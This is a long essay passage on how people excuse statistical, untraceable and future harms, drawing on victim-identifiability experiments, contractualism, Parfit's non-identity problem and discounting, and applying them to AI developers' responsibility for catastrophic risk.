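Schelling thought that people treat particular and statistical deaths differently because they feel differently about them. A particular person's death stirs guilt and awe, he wrote, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". This explanation is hard to test because a name or photograph also reveals details such as the victim's age, and people may be responding to those details.

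Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by revealing nothing about the victim. In a game, 76 students each received $10 in tokens. Half lost theirs by drawing a card, and the others could each share their money with one of the losers. Some drew their loser's number before deciding how much to give, while others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

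The same researchers approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh and paid them $5 to fill in a survey. Each person also got a letter asking for money to build a house for one of four needy families. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen the family, and half said it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

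Photographs seemed to have a larger effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, asked 121 people on a campus to give some of the $5 they had just earned to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture of a hungry girl and read about her gave $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to the girl to $1.36 but left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. If these results are right, asking people to think harder makes them treat victims more equally only by making them less generous to the ones they can see.

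Later work gives good reason to doubt the earlier findings. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identification accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect appeared mainly for a single victim, or when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation. In the three largest studies it was close to zero.

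Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed these studies in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found signs that positive results had been more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002. They also tried and failed to reproduce the finding of Small and colleagues. Another team repeated an experiment by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov with 1,835 Americans, who read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details changed how much people said they would give.

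Identified victims may still affect people's feelings. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports several experiments in which a child's picture or story raised emotion without making people more willing to donate. In one of them, a letter that parents wrote to their child, who had died of cancer, moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work but made them less willing to donate.

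Real rescues are not much better as evidence, because psychologists cite the appeals that drew donations and not those for identified children that raised nothing. They often cite Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 from the public.

### People who do the harm themselves

Someone who keeps $5 instead of donating it to a hungry girl did not cause the girl's hunger, so experiments on giving are only indirect evidence about how people excuse harm they cause. A few researchers have studied people who gain by hurting someone else.

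In Sah and Loewenstein's *More Affected = More Neglected* (2011), 171 people in Pittsburgh advised a stranger on how many dots in a grid were filled in. The adviser saw all 900 dots, of which 455 were filled, but the stranger saw only nine. Some advisers earned more if the stranger guessed too high, although the stranger would then earn nothing. These advisers suggested 523 on average when they knew the stranger's first name and age, and 573 when they did not. Advisers whose pay depended on the stranger being right suggested about the same number in both cases. The evidence is weaker than these averages make it look, because a direct test of whether anonymity mattered more to advisers with a conflict of interest was inconclusive.

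In a second experiment, all 160 advisers had a conflict of interest. They suggested 496 when advising one named person and 573 when advising one unnamed person. When advising five people, they suggested about 590 whether or not they knew the names. Knowing who the victims were therefore restrained advisers when there was one victim, but not when there were five.

The most relevant finding for denial of the victim is how the advisers judged their own advice. In the first experiment, those who misled an unnamed stranger rated their advice about as highly as advisers with no reason to mislead anyone. Those who misled a named person thought worse of their advice, even though it was less biased. Sah and Loewenstein later offered everyone $2 for an accurate private estimate, and those who had misled an unnamed stranger still guessed too high. They may have partly believed their own exaggeration.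 Sykes and Matza suspected something similar of offenders, who may be only dimly aware that they have a victim.

Yam and Reynolds (2016), in *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior*, found that people treated anonymous victims worse than identified ones. In three experiments, participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims, divided money with them less fairly and cheated them more. Participants expected to feel less guilty about harming anonymous victims, and this accounted for the difference.

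Spreading the damage over several people may have a similar effect. In *Careful Cheating*, Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer (2016) asked students to predict twenty coin tosses and report how many they got right. Each correct prediction they reported earned them money at an opponent's expense, and nobody checked. Honest students would average ten. Students facing one opponent reported 10.8, and those facing a group of four reported 11.5. In another study, Amir and colleagues told students exactly what each member of the group would lose, and the difference disappeared. Students seem to have found it easier to excuse a loss to "the group" than the same loss broken down by person.

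But a larger experiment found the opposite. In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 764 people in China roll a die and report the number, with higher numbers earning more. Some shared a pot of ¥7 with another player, so lying took money from that person. For the rest, lying took money only from the researchers' budget. About 30% cheated when there was a concrete victim, and 22% when there was not. Sharing a pot may have made the other player seem like a rival, and people sometimes find it easier to justify cheating a competitor. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it may also be due to chance.

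Other people's judgements matter too, since an excuse works better if bystanders accept it. *Nameless + Harmless = Blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010) reported five experiments in which people condemned wrongdoing less when nobody could identify the victim or when no harm resulted. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a replication that did not confirm the result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. The paper would otherwise be almost ideal evidence about both denials.

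People plausibly harm unnamed victims more readily, but this is far from established. The experiments also mostly involve small sums of money, and an executive weighing a risk of mass death may think quite differently.

### Whether unnamed victims have weaker claims

People who judge policies by adding up costs and benefits count a death the same whether or not the victim can be named beforehand. The question is harder for contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To find those rules, they compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together, so a million mild headaches cannot outweigh one death.

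Suppose a policy will kill one person in a million, and nobody knows whom. Contractualists who judge a policy "ex ante" look at each person's prospects beforehand, so for them the strongest objection is only a one-in-a-million chance of death. Those who judge it "ex post" look at the losses people end up with, and the strongest objection is then somebody's death.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves every child with a permanent limp. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and an independent 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

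If a 0.1% chance of death is better than a certain limp, Vaccine 2 gives every child better prospects than Vaccine 1, so no child can object to it beforehand. But Vaccine 3 means certain death for 1,000 children, who could object because death is worse than any other child's limp. An ex ante contractualist may therefore choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but may not choose Vaccine 3 over it, even though about 1,000 children would die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. On this view, victims have weaker claims if nobody can name them in advance.

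Ex post contractualists can reply that somebody will certainly die under Vaccine 2 as well, and that each death is a far greater loss than a limp. Some people think ex post contractualists should treat the two vaccines alike, under a principle that Zameska calls "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss". But this principle could forbid many ordinary activities. It could rule out letting millions of people drive to the seaside, for example, because somebody will die on the way and nobody's day at the beach is worth as much as a life.

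The ex ante view also has a problem, which Suikkanen describes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* as giving moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. Suppose the 1,000 children have the fatal gene but nobody has tested for it. As far as the doctors know, each child has a 0.1% chance of death, so the view allows them to use Vaccine 3, but it would not if a laboratory ran the test. The same children would die from using Vaccine 3 with or without the test, yet the doctors would have a reason not to have it done. A company in their position could keep its victims' claims weak by never finding out who the victims were.

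A defender of the ex ante view could say that the real probabilities matter, not what the doctors know. On that view, the children with the gene were always certain to die, so Vaccine 3 was wrong before anyone ran the test. But this raises the same problem as Rowe's perfect predictor, who knew which ball would leave the lottery machine. If existing facts settle who will die in most cases, very few victims are statistical, and the ex ante view permits much less than it seemed to.

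Michael Otsuka, a contributor to *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, makes the wrong depend on the probability that *someone* will be killed. Under Vaccine 2 that probability is almost exactly one, so the victims' objection keeps nearly all its force even though nobody can name them. This approach makes names irrelevant, but the trip to the seaside is again hard to justify. Suikkanen suggests a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

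The ex ante view can also favour a few people in great danger over many in slight danger. Suppose a hospital can either save one patient who has a 50% chance of dying or remove a one-in-10,000 risk from a million people. The second option prevents 100 expected deaths, but the patient has by far the strongest individual claim. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the ex ante view captures many people's intuitions about such choices, though perhaps not all of them.

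Even this view does little to support the claim that a statistical harm has no victims to answer to. If ten thousand people drink water containing the factory's solvent, nobody knows which ten will get cancer, but each of the ten thousand has a complaint about a one-in-a-thousand risk and can make it today in her own name. The manager may be able to answer them by showing that they benefit from the factory, but he can't say that nobody is there to complain.

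### Two ways to expect 8,000 deaths

A danger can be statistical because nobody knows whom it will kill, or because nobody knows whether it will kill anyone. Two imaginary cases show the difference. In case A, each of the world's eight billion people independently faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. In case B, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together.

| | Case A | Case B |
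|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Who the victims would be | nobody can say | everyone |

Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying. In case A, this is also a good forecast, since the actual number would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. In case B, the expected number is also 8,000, but that many deaths cannot occur. Most likely nobody would die, and we already know who would die if anyone did.

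The theories disagree about which case is worse. Ex ante contractualists who consider only each person's risk of death would say each person has the same complaint in both. On Otsuka's approach, case A is far worse, because somebody is almost certain to die in it. Many people would say case B is worse, because it could leave nobody to mourn, rebuild or learn from the mistake, and could prevent later generations from being born.

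Human extinction caused by AI would resemble case B. People alive today may not know whether the danger is real, but each can name themselves as a victim if it is. If extinction came in forty years, some of them would already have died of other causes and other people would have been born, but that uncertainty is about the date, and nobody alive at the time would escape.

Many lesser AI harms are closer to case A. Suppose people ask a chatbot a billion medical questions a year, and one answer in a million persuades someone to skip a treatment that would have saved their life. About a thousand people would die each year. The company could be nearly sure of this beforehand without being able to name any of the victims, and it might still be unable to name them after they had died.

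In case A, simple multiplication shows that people will get hurt. Denial of the victim is the more natural excuse there, because a developer can accept the figure of a thousand deaths without picturing a person. Denial of injury fits case B better. The developer knows exactly who would die, including his own children, but he can say that the deaths will almost certainly never happen.

People can overlook victims even when they could name them in advance. In Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment, advisers misled five named people as badly as five unnamed ones, and eight billion names are much harder to keep in mind than five. Someone could therefore lose sight of the victims of extinction too, but they would have to overlook people they see every day, whereas the developer of the chatbot may never meet anyone it harms.

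A catastrophe short of extinction can invite both denials. If AI helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed fifty million people, the deaths would come from a single event that might never happen, as in case B, and nobody could say beforehand who would die, as in case A. A developer could call the attack speculative and also fail to imagine anyone dying in it.

### Small chances of enormous losses

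People who deny injury in case B are often right about what will happen. When the chance of harm is one in a million, "it will almost certainly never happen" is true, and someone who says it may reasonably wonder why we should treat the danger like 8,000 deaths.

One answer starts from what people would pay for their own safety. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to the person who faces it. Eight billion people would together pay $80 billion to remove the risk in case A, though the true figure would be lower because poorer people can afford less. Each person's own risk is the same in case B, so someone who cares only about her own survival should pay $10 there too. The large total comes from adding up the modest concern people already show when they buy smoke alarms, and doesn't depend on any strange reasoning about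 extinction.

Critics worry that multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can justify unreasonable demands. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill 10<sup>20</sup> people in another universe. If you think there is a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths from refusing is 100,000, so it seems that you should hand over the wallet. If you still refuse, he can always name a bigger number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Many of them conclude that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, or that beyond some point a larger loss should make little difference.

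The mugging works because the stranger can increase the loss without limit. If we count only people now alive, the loss cannot exceed about eight billion deaths. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then mean 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify very little. The problem becomes serious when someone adds the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because then even that chance can outweigh almost anything.

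If we ignored every individual risk below one in 100,000, we would ignore all 8,000 deaths in case A. The rule looks safer in case B, because a single one-in-a-million gamble will probably turn out fine. But the risks of many such gambles would add up, as the risks of successive AI releases do.

A better objection is that nobody can measure such small probabilities. A chance of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths and one in a billion means eight, but no evidence about AI could distinguish the two. This is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who defends an expensive policy by multiplying a guess of 0.0001% by the world's population and anyone who rejects the policy because his own guess is a thousand times smaller.

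Most published estimates for AI are not that small. The lowest figure from the forecasting tournament is a 0.01% chance of a disaster by 2030 that kills about 800 million people. That amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and the probability is a hundred times the one in case B. If the chance of extinction were 3%, every living person would have a complaint about a 3% chance of death, which is thirty times the risk each child faced from Vaccine 2. These estimates may be badly wrong, but people reasonably insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 3%, so acting on a risk of that size is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

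Tiny probabilities matter when a developer considers one precaution at a time. Suppose an extra month of safety testing would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. That would save 800 lives in expectation, yet the developer could dismiss the change as too small to notice. The developer could say the same about each of a thousand such precautions. If their effects add up, skipping them all would raise the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, adding 800,000 expected deaths.

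## People who do not yet exist

The 800,000 expected deaths from skipping a thousand precautions are all deaths of people alive today. A catastrophe later in the century would also kill people who have not been born yet. The victims of a disaster in 2080, for example, would fall into three groups. Some are already alive, such as a girl who is five today and would be fifty-nine when it happened. Others will be born before then whatever anyone decides today. The rest would exist only because of the decision that led to the disaster, since a different decision would have led to different people being born.

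The fact that a victim does not exist yet does not excuse harming her if she will exist anyway. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The same child would have walked through the wood unharmed if that person had buried the glass, so he harmed her. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives a similar example of a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands of people, all of whom would still have been born, and would have escaped this harm, if he had checked it.

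People whose existence depends on the decision are much harder to describe as victims.

### The depletion case

Very small events affect who is born. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell, and if our parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Parfit mentions a British miners' strike in 1974 that made television close down an hour early, changing the timing of thousands of conceptions. A large economic policy changes where people work and whom they marry, and its effects spread with each generation. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

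In Parfit's example, a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, life will be slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. Most people object that this would be bad for the later generations, but there is an argument that it would not:

1. The people who live with the shortage have lives worth living.
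2. If the community had conserved the resources, those particular people would never have existed.
3. Having a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
4. So depletion leaves none of these people worse off than they would have been.
5. A choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone.
6. So depletion is not wrong.

The non-identity problem supports a stronger denial of the victim than the kind Sykes and Matza describe, in which the offender is only dimly aware of the people he hurts. Someone who uses the non-identity argument can picture future people vividly and still say that he left none of them worse off, because they would not have existed if he had acted differently.

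Suppose decisions that AI companies make in the 2020s lead to a disaster in 2200 that kills a million people. By then AI has changed daily life so much that none of those people would have been born if the companies had decided differently. An executive could admit that the deaths were terrible and still truthfully say that each person killed had a good life that they would not otherwise have had.

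Parfit accepts the argument as far as the fourth step but rejects the fifth, which he calls "Wrongs Require Victims". He tests it with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. In one, doctors would test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treat it. In the other, they would test women before pregnancy for a condition that would cause the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise them to wait. Either programme would mean a thousand fewer disabled children a year. If the government cancels the tests during pregnancy, a thousand people a year can say that its decision left them disabled when they would have been healthy. If it cancels the earlier tests, nobody can say this, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, which would mean that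 it makes no difference whether anyone is worse off, but he knows people who do not share this intuition.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports David Boonin's view that we misjudge these cases because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made the person worse off. It objects that philosophers who clearly distinguish the two still think depletion is wrong. This is only weak evidence against Boonin, because a mistaken intuition can persist after we recognize the mistake, as an optical illusion does after we measure the lines.

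Another reply is that most people who make such decisions have never heard of the non-identity problem. Parfit imagines a drunk driver who crashes into you, causing you to lose a leg. A year later the injury keeps you out of a war in which you would have been killed. The driver is still to blame, because he could only have expected to make your life worse. Similarly, we can blame an executive who believes he is risking the lives of people who will exist whatever he decides, even if he is mistaken about that. But this reply fails once he learns of the non-identity problem, and it would be odd if learning of it made the risk acceptable.

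### Comparing outcomes instead of people

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes Clare, who knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease and live only to forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most of us think she should wait, although having a child now would not be worse for that child.

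A principle from Parfit's earlier work explains why. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. This principle also counts against depletion, provided the two policies lead to equally large populations. Because it doesn't require a victim, we can accept everything the executive says about the dead of 2200 and still hold that he did wrong.

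Real policies also change how many people live, and Parfit's principle does not cover such cases. One way to extend it is to add up everyone's wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people have lives worth 80 units each, for a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of one trillion, so their world would be better by this measure. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion".

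Comparing averages avoids that result but leads to others that are hardly more attractive. It implies that having a very happy child would be wrong if everyone else were happier still. It also implies that if everyone's life were hellish, adding people whose lives were slightly less hellish, but still much worse than no life at all, would be an improvement. Philosophers have proposed several compromises, but nobody has found a principle that handles every case and that most philosophers accept.

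### Harm without a comparison

The fourth step of the argument treats "worse off than they would have been" as the test of harm. Seana Shiffrin rejects this test. She argues that if someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, you have been harmed, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury.

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, applies the same idea to a lax policy on radioactive waste. The policy saves people today some inconvenience, but it will cause deformities and early deaths from cancer among people who would not otherwise have existed. Harman holds that causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms that person, whatever would have happened otherwise. If harm requires a comparison, the person's condition can be compared with a life in normal health, including a normal lifespan.

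This means that a surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove an appendix also harms him. Harman accepts that, but says the surgeon is justified because the patient would suffer far more without the operation. She argues that the good things in the lives of the people who get cancer don't justify the waste policy in the same way, because a stricter policy would give comparable benefits to the people who existed instead, without giving them cancer. Since the benefits to future people are roughly equal under either policy, the remaining comparison is between serious harm to them and inconvenience to us.

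On Harman's account, the disaster of 2200 has victims, because dying early in an explosion or a pandemic is a clear case of harm. The account does less to explain what is wrong with depletion. People who are much poorer than others would have been can still live long, healthy lives, and then they are in none of the bad states on Harman's list. She could add poverty to the list, but critics already complain that it is unclear what belongs there. They also object to using the word "harm" for both a surgeon's incision and a pointless stabbing. Parfit allows that we might say someone who is no worse off has been harmed, but doubts that this is harm in a morally relevant sense.

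Harman's view also seems to imply that all parents harm their children, since every life contains some pain and illness. Harman can reply that ordinary parents cannot give a child the benefits of life without some pain and illness, whereas the people choosing a waste policy have a safer alternative.

### Rights that a person can hold against her own origins

James Woodward argues that people can be wronged without being made worse off. He borrows the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent still violates his right not to face discrimination.

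Woodward holds that future people also have a right that others not knowingly adopt policies that will kill, injure or poison them, at least when a safer policy is available and there is no strong reason against it. On this view, a woman who dies in 2200 has her own complaint against the people who caused the disaster, even though she owes them her existence. This fits well with the idea that imposing a risk can violate someone's rights without injuring her.

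Parfit replies that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. Surgeons assume something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient to save his life. David Velleman answers that being glad to have been born does not waive anyone's right to a decent start. That seems correct, since a person can be grateful for her life and still resent what somebody did to it. But it leaves open how much the right should count when respecting it would have meant she never lived.

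Appealing to rights can also make too many acts wrong. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, an enslaved couple seem to violate their child's rights by having a child who will certainly be enslaved. Most of us would blame the slaveholder, not the parents. Woodward allows that weighty reasons can justify violating a right, but Harman objects that he does not explain where the rights he describes come from. Woodward denies that anyone has a right against an amputation needed to save her life, yet he says people have a right against nuclear waste without which they would never have lived.

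In another reply, Melinda Roberts challenges the comparison and argues that the people who suffer can be worse off. Before the community chose, nobody could have predicted which egg and sperm would meet two centuries later, so any particular person had a tiny chance of existing under either policy. If the chance was about equal under both and the person's life would have been better under conservation, their prospects were better under conservation too. The reply depends on treating the two chances as equal, and it works less well for someone like Clare, who can avoid having a sick child only by having a different one.

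### When nobody comes afterwards

In all these cases, other people would have taken the place of those who suffer. Extinction is different because it kills everyone alive and prevents anyone else from being born.

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley discusses "person-affecting" views, on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on when or whether she exists. People who hold such views typically think that, other things equal, we never have to create extra people or make their existence more likely. A couple who decide against having a child have not wronged the child they might have had, because there is no such child. By the same reasoning, extinction does not wrong the people who would have been born later.

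It can be correct to deny that the unborn are victims of extinction, but extinction would still have victims among the living. Nearly all of the eight billion people alive today would lose years of life they would otherwise have had. Because these people already exist, their deaths count in full on a person-affecting view.

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people alive today, but ten billion if we also count everyone who could live on Earth in the future. The larger figure uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, reported by Häggström, of 10<sup>16</sup> future people. But most of the ten billion are people who would never be born, so "deaths" is a misleading word for them. The larger figure should persuade only someone who already thinks that preventing a good life is a loss comparable to ending one.

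Person-affecting views also have awkward consequences. If only effects on particular people matter, there would be nothing bad about humanity ending because everyone alive freely chose to have no children, lived comfortably to ninety and died without regret. Many people find that hard to believe. Defenders must also explain why it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable but acceptable not to create a happy one. One answer is that the miserable child would exist to suffer a loss, while a happy child who is never created would not. Thornley argues that imaginary cases in which one person splits into two force defenders either to face versions of their rivals' difficulties or to admit that their views are not so person-affecting after all.

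### Valuing humanity itself

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity survives. Extinction differs in that no one is left alive afterward. Many people think this makes extinction worse than the deaths alone, and some of them attribute the difference to the good lives that would never be lived.

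Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers another explanation, which is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. Someone who values a language for its own sake wants people to keep speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, we could have a reason to keep humanity going without having any reason to create as many happy people as possible. This would explain why the comfortable, childless ending is a loss, while avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

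On Frick's account, something valuable would disappear, but that does not mean that people who never existed would have been injured.

It is also unclear what has to survive. Frick imagines a series of human generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge of those before it. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. The paper *‘Humanity’* cites this scenario as an example of how "humanity" can seem almost like a corporate entity, independent of its members. Without a better account of "humanity", we can't easily say what we would lose if people lived on in comfort but permanently lost control to AI.

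### Counting later deaths for less

Some people agree that future victims matter but give them less weight the later they are harmed. Economists often do this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a hundred deaths fifty years from now count for about as much as twenty-three today, because each is weighted by 1/1.03<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.23.

Discounting future deaths gives absurd results over long periods. Parfit notes that at an annual rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, so a government disposing of nuclear waste could treat a distant catastrophe as trivial. Even at 3%, a ruler in 1526 would have had to consider one death that year worse than two and a half million deaths today. Parfit compares distance in time to distance in space. A man who shoots an arrow into a distant wood, where he should know there may be people, cannot excuse himself by saying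 that the person he hit was far away.

Uncertainty is a much better reason to give less weight to a distant danger. Suppose a buried tank will kill a hundred people in fifty years unless someone makes it safe, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone will. The chance that it is still dangerous after fifty years is 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 22%, so we should expect about twenty-two deaths. The official who discounts for time alone gets almost the same number, twenty-three, but he may be certain that a hundred people will die, whereas here there is a 78% chance that nobody will. If engineers discovered that nobody could ever repair the tank, we should expect all hundred deaths, but the official would still count twenty-three.

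People should also allow for uncertainty only once. A forecast of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2076 may already include the chance that researchers solve the problem first. If it does, reducing the figure again for that reason would count that chance twice.

Discounting money is more reasonable, because about $23 invested at 3% a year grows to $100 in fifty years. This can be a reason to save now and pay for protection later, if later protection would work as well. It does not make the deaths matter less, and saving does not help if the protection has to be in place before a system is built.

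### If the danger is only years away

Häggström sees good reasons to care about distant generations, but he now considers them an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill everyone now alive by 2030.

If he is right about the timing, the puzzles about unborn people hardly affect the case for restraint. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if a catastrophe killed everyone four years from now, more than nine in ten of the victims would be people alive today. Their existence does not depend on decisions that AI companies have yet to make. Discounting would not change much either, because at 3% a year, a death four years away still counts for 0.89 of a death today.

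Many people expect any catastrophe to come later, if at all, and most of the people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born. But a developer can cite the non-identity problem only against complaints from people conceived after its decision. A girl born in 2028 may owe her existence to the release of a model in 2026. If a company is deciding in 2035 whether to release a new model that could kill her, however, it cannot claim that she owes her existence to that release.

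The same reasoning applies to benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that action on climate change probably won't make any particular person in the distant future better off, because different people will exist if we act. The same is true of the cures and wealth that AI might bring in 2200. A developer who says he cannot have wronged the people of that time, because they would not have existed without him, therefore cannot justify the risk by saying he will have made them better off.

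## Harm that cannot be traced to one developer

The girl born in 2028 would have a good complaint against whoever released the model that led to her death in 2035, but her parents might never find out who that was. Suppose she dies in a pandemic, and investigators conclude that the terrorists who made the virus used AI. If models from four companies each answered a few of their questions, no single company contributed much. If the terrorists already knew most of what they needed, they might have succeeded without AI, and the harm from AI may show up only statistically, as a rise in the number of attacks. If they used one model but could have got the same answers from three others, everyone may know which company's model helped, but that company can argue that the girl would have died anyway.

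In each case, a company could say that nobody can trace an injury to it. The reason the injury cannot be traced determines whether the company is denying the injury itself or only its own responsibility for it.

### Forty people among 140

Suppose a factory's chemical reaches a million people, and the number who get a certain disease rises from 100 to 140. For simplicity, assume that the chemical protects nobody and does not merely make people ill sooner. It has injured 40 people, but doctors cannot tell them apart from the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway. For each of the 140 patients, the chance that the chemical caused her illness is 40/140, or about 29%. In a civil case, a patient usually has to show that the company more likely than not caused her illness, so all 140 would lose and the company would pay nothing.

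*Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) gives the real example of vinyl chloride, which factories use to make plastic. Scientists know how likely a given exposure is to cause liver cancer, but they cannot be certain that it caused any particular patient's cancer.

If an exposure multiplies the number of cases by R, the chance that it caused any one patient's illness is (R − 1)/R, which passes 50% only when cases more than double. If the chemical raised the number of cases from 100 to 201, rather than to 140, that chance would be 101/201, just over half, and all 201 patients could win, including the 100 the chemical didn't harm. At $1 million per case, the company would pay nothing for $40 million of harm but $201 million for $101 million of harm.

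The company can truthfully tell each of the 140 that its chemical probably did not make her ill, but it cannot conclude from this that the chemical probably made nobody ill. That would be like concluding that a large raffle will probably have no winner because each ticket will probably lose.

The forty extra cases are also easy to miss in a small population. Among a million people, where 100 cases are expected, chance typically moves the count by about ten (the square root of 100), so a rise of forty stands out. In a town of ten thousand, the expected number of cases goes from 1 to 1.4, and no study of that town alone could reliably detect the change. A company that looked only there could honestly report that it had found no sign of injury, but this would be very weak evidence that no one had been harmed.

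If the company says nobody was hurt because nobody can identify a victim, it falsely denies the injury. If it accepts that forty people were hurt but says another firm's chemical may have hurt them, it denies responsibility, which it can do only if another firm released the same chemical. If the company was the only source, all forty are its victims, even though nobody can identify any of them.

The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose criminals shut down the computers of 100 hospitals a year, and that number rises to 140 after AI makes hacking easier. Few of the hospitals could show that their attackers needed AI. The cause of the increase is also harder to establish than in the chemical case, because attacks might have risen anyway and there is no country without AI to compare with.

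But AI developers can often keep better records than a chemical company could. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can search its logs for the attackers' questions, though developers usually cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded. So some of the harm will be untraceable only because nobody kept a record, and a developer that chose not to keep one has a weak defense if it cites the lack of evidence.

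### What industries said about slow diseases

Companies whose products cause disease years later have had a long time to use this uncertainty. In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) examined the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They coded internal documents and public statements about the industries' research for "moral disengagement", the ways people avoid condemning themselves for harmful conduct. These include disputing or minimising the harm, spreading responsibility around, comparing one's conduct with something worse, and blaming critics or victims. The list overlaps heavily with Sykes and Matza's.

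Each industry used all but one of the modes. Some of these excuses are hard to reconcile, since a company that believes its product hurts nobody has no responsibility to pass on to others. The researchers cite, among other material, a 1946 item from the industry-backed Industrial Hygiene Foundation titled "Silicosis is not threat to workers' health".

Many of the documents came from the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who collected them for their own research on these industries. The study is good evidence that companies made such excuses, but it doesn't show how often they made them or whether makers of harmless products respond differently to accusations. Like McKie with climate change, the researchers could rely on settled evidence of harm.

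One common way to dispute harm is to point to other causes. *Manufacturing doubt about harm* (2024), a summary from Britain's Association of Directors of Public Health, describes an experiment in which 3,297 people read either an industry message of this kind or a scientifically supported statement. The topics were fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks. According to Movendi, which campaigns against harm from alcohol, the industry messages left people significantly less certain that the products were harmful, or wrongly certain that they were not. The effect was greater among those who knew less to begin with.

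Such messages can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. Lung cancer does have other causes, and 100 of the 140 patients fell ill from one of them.

### A thousand torturers

When many people contribute to a harm, each may say that his own part was too small to hurt anyone. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers who have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns cause him severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

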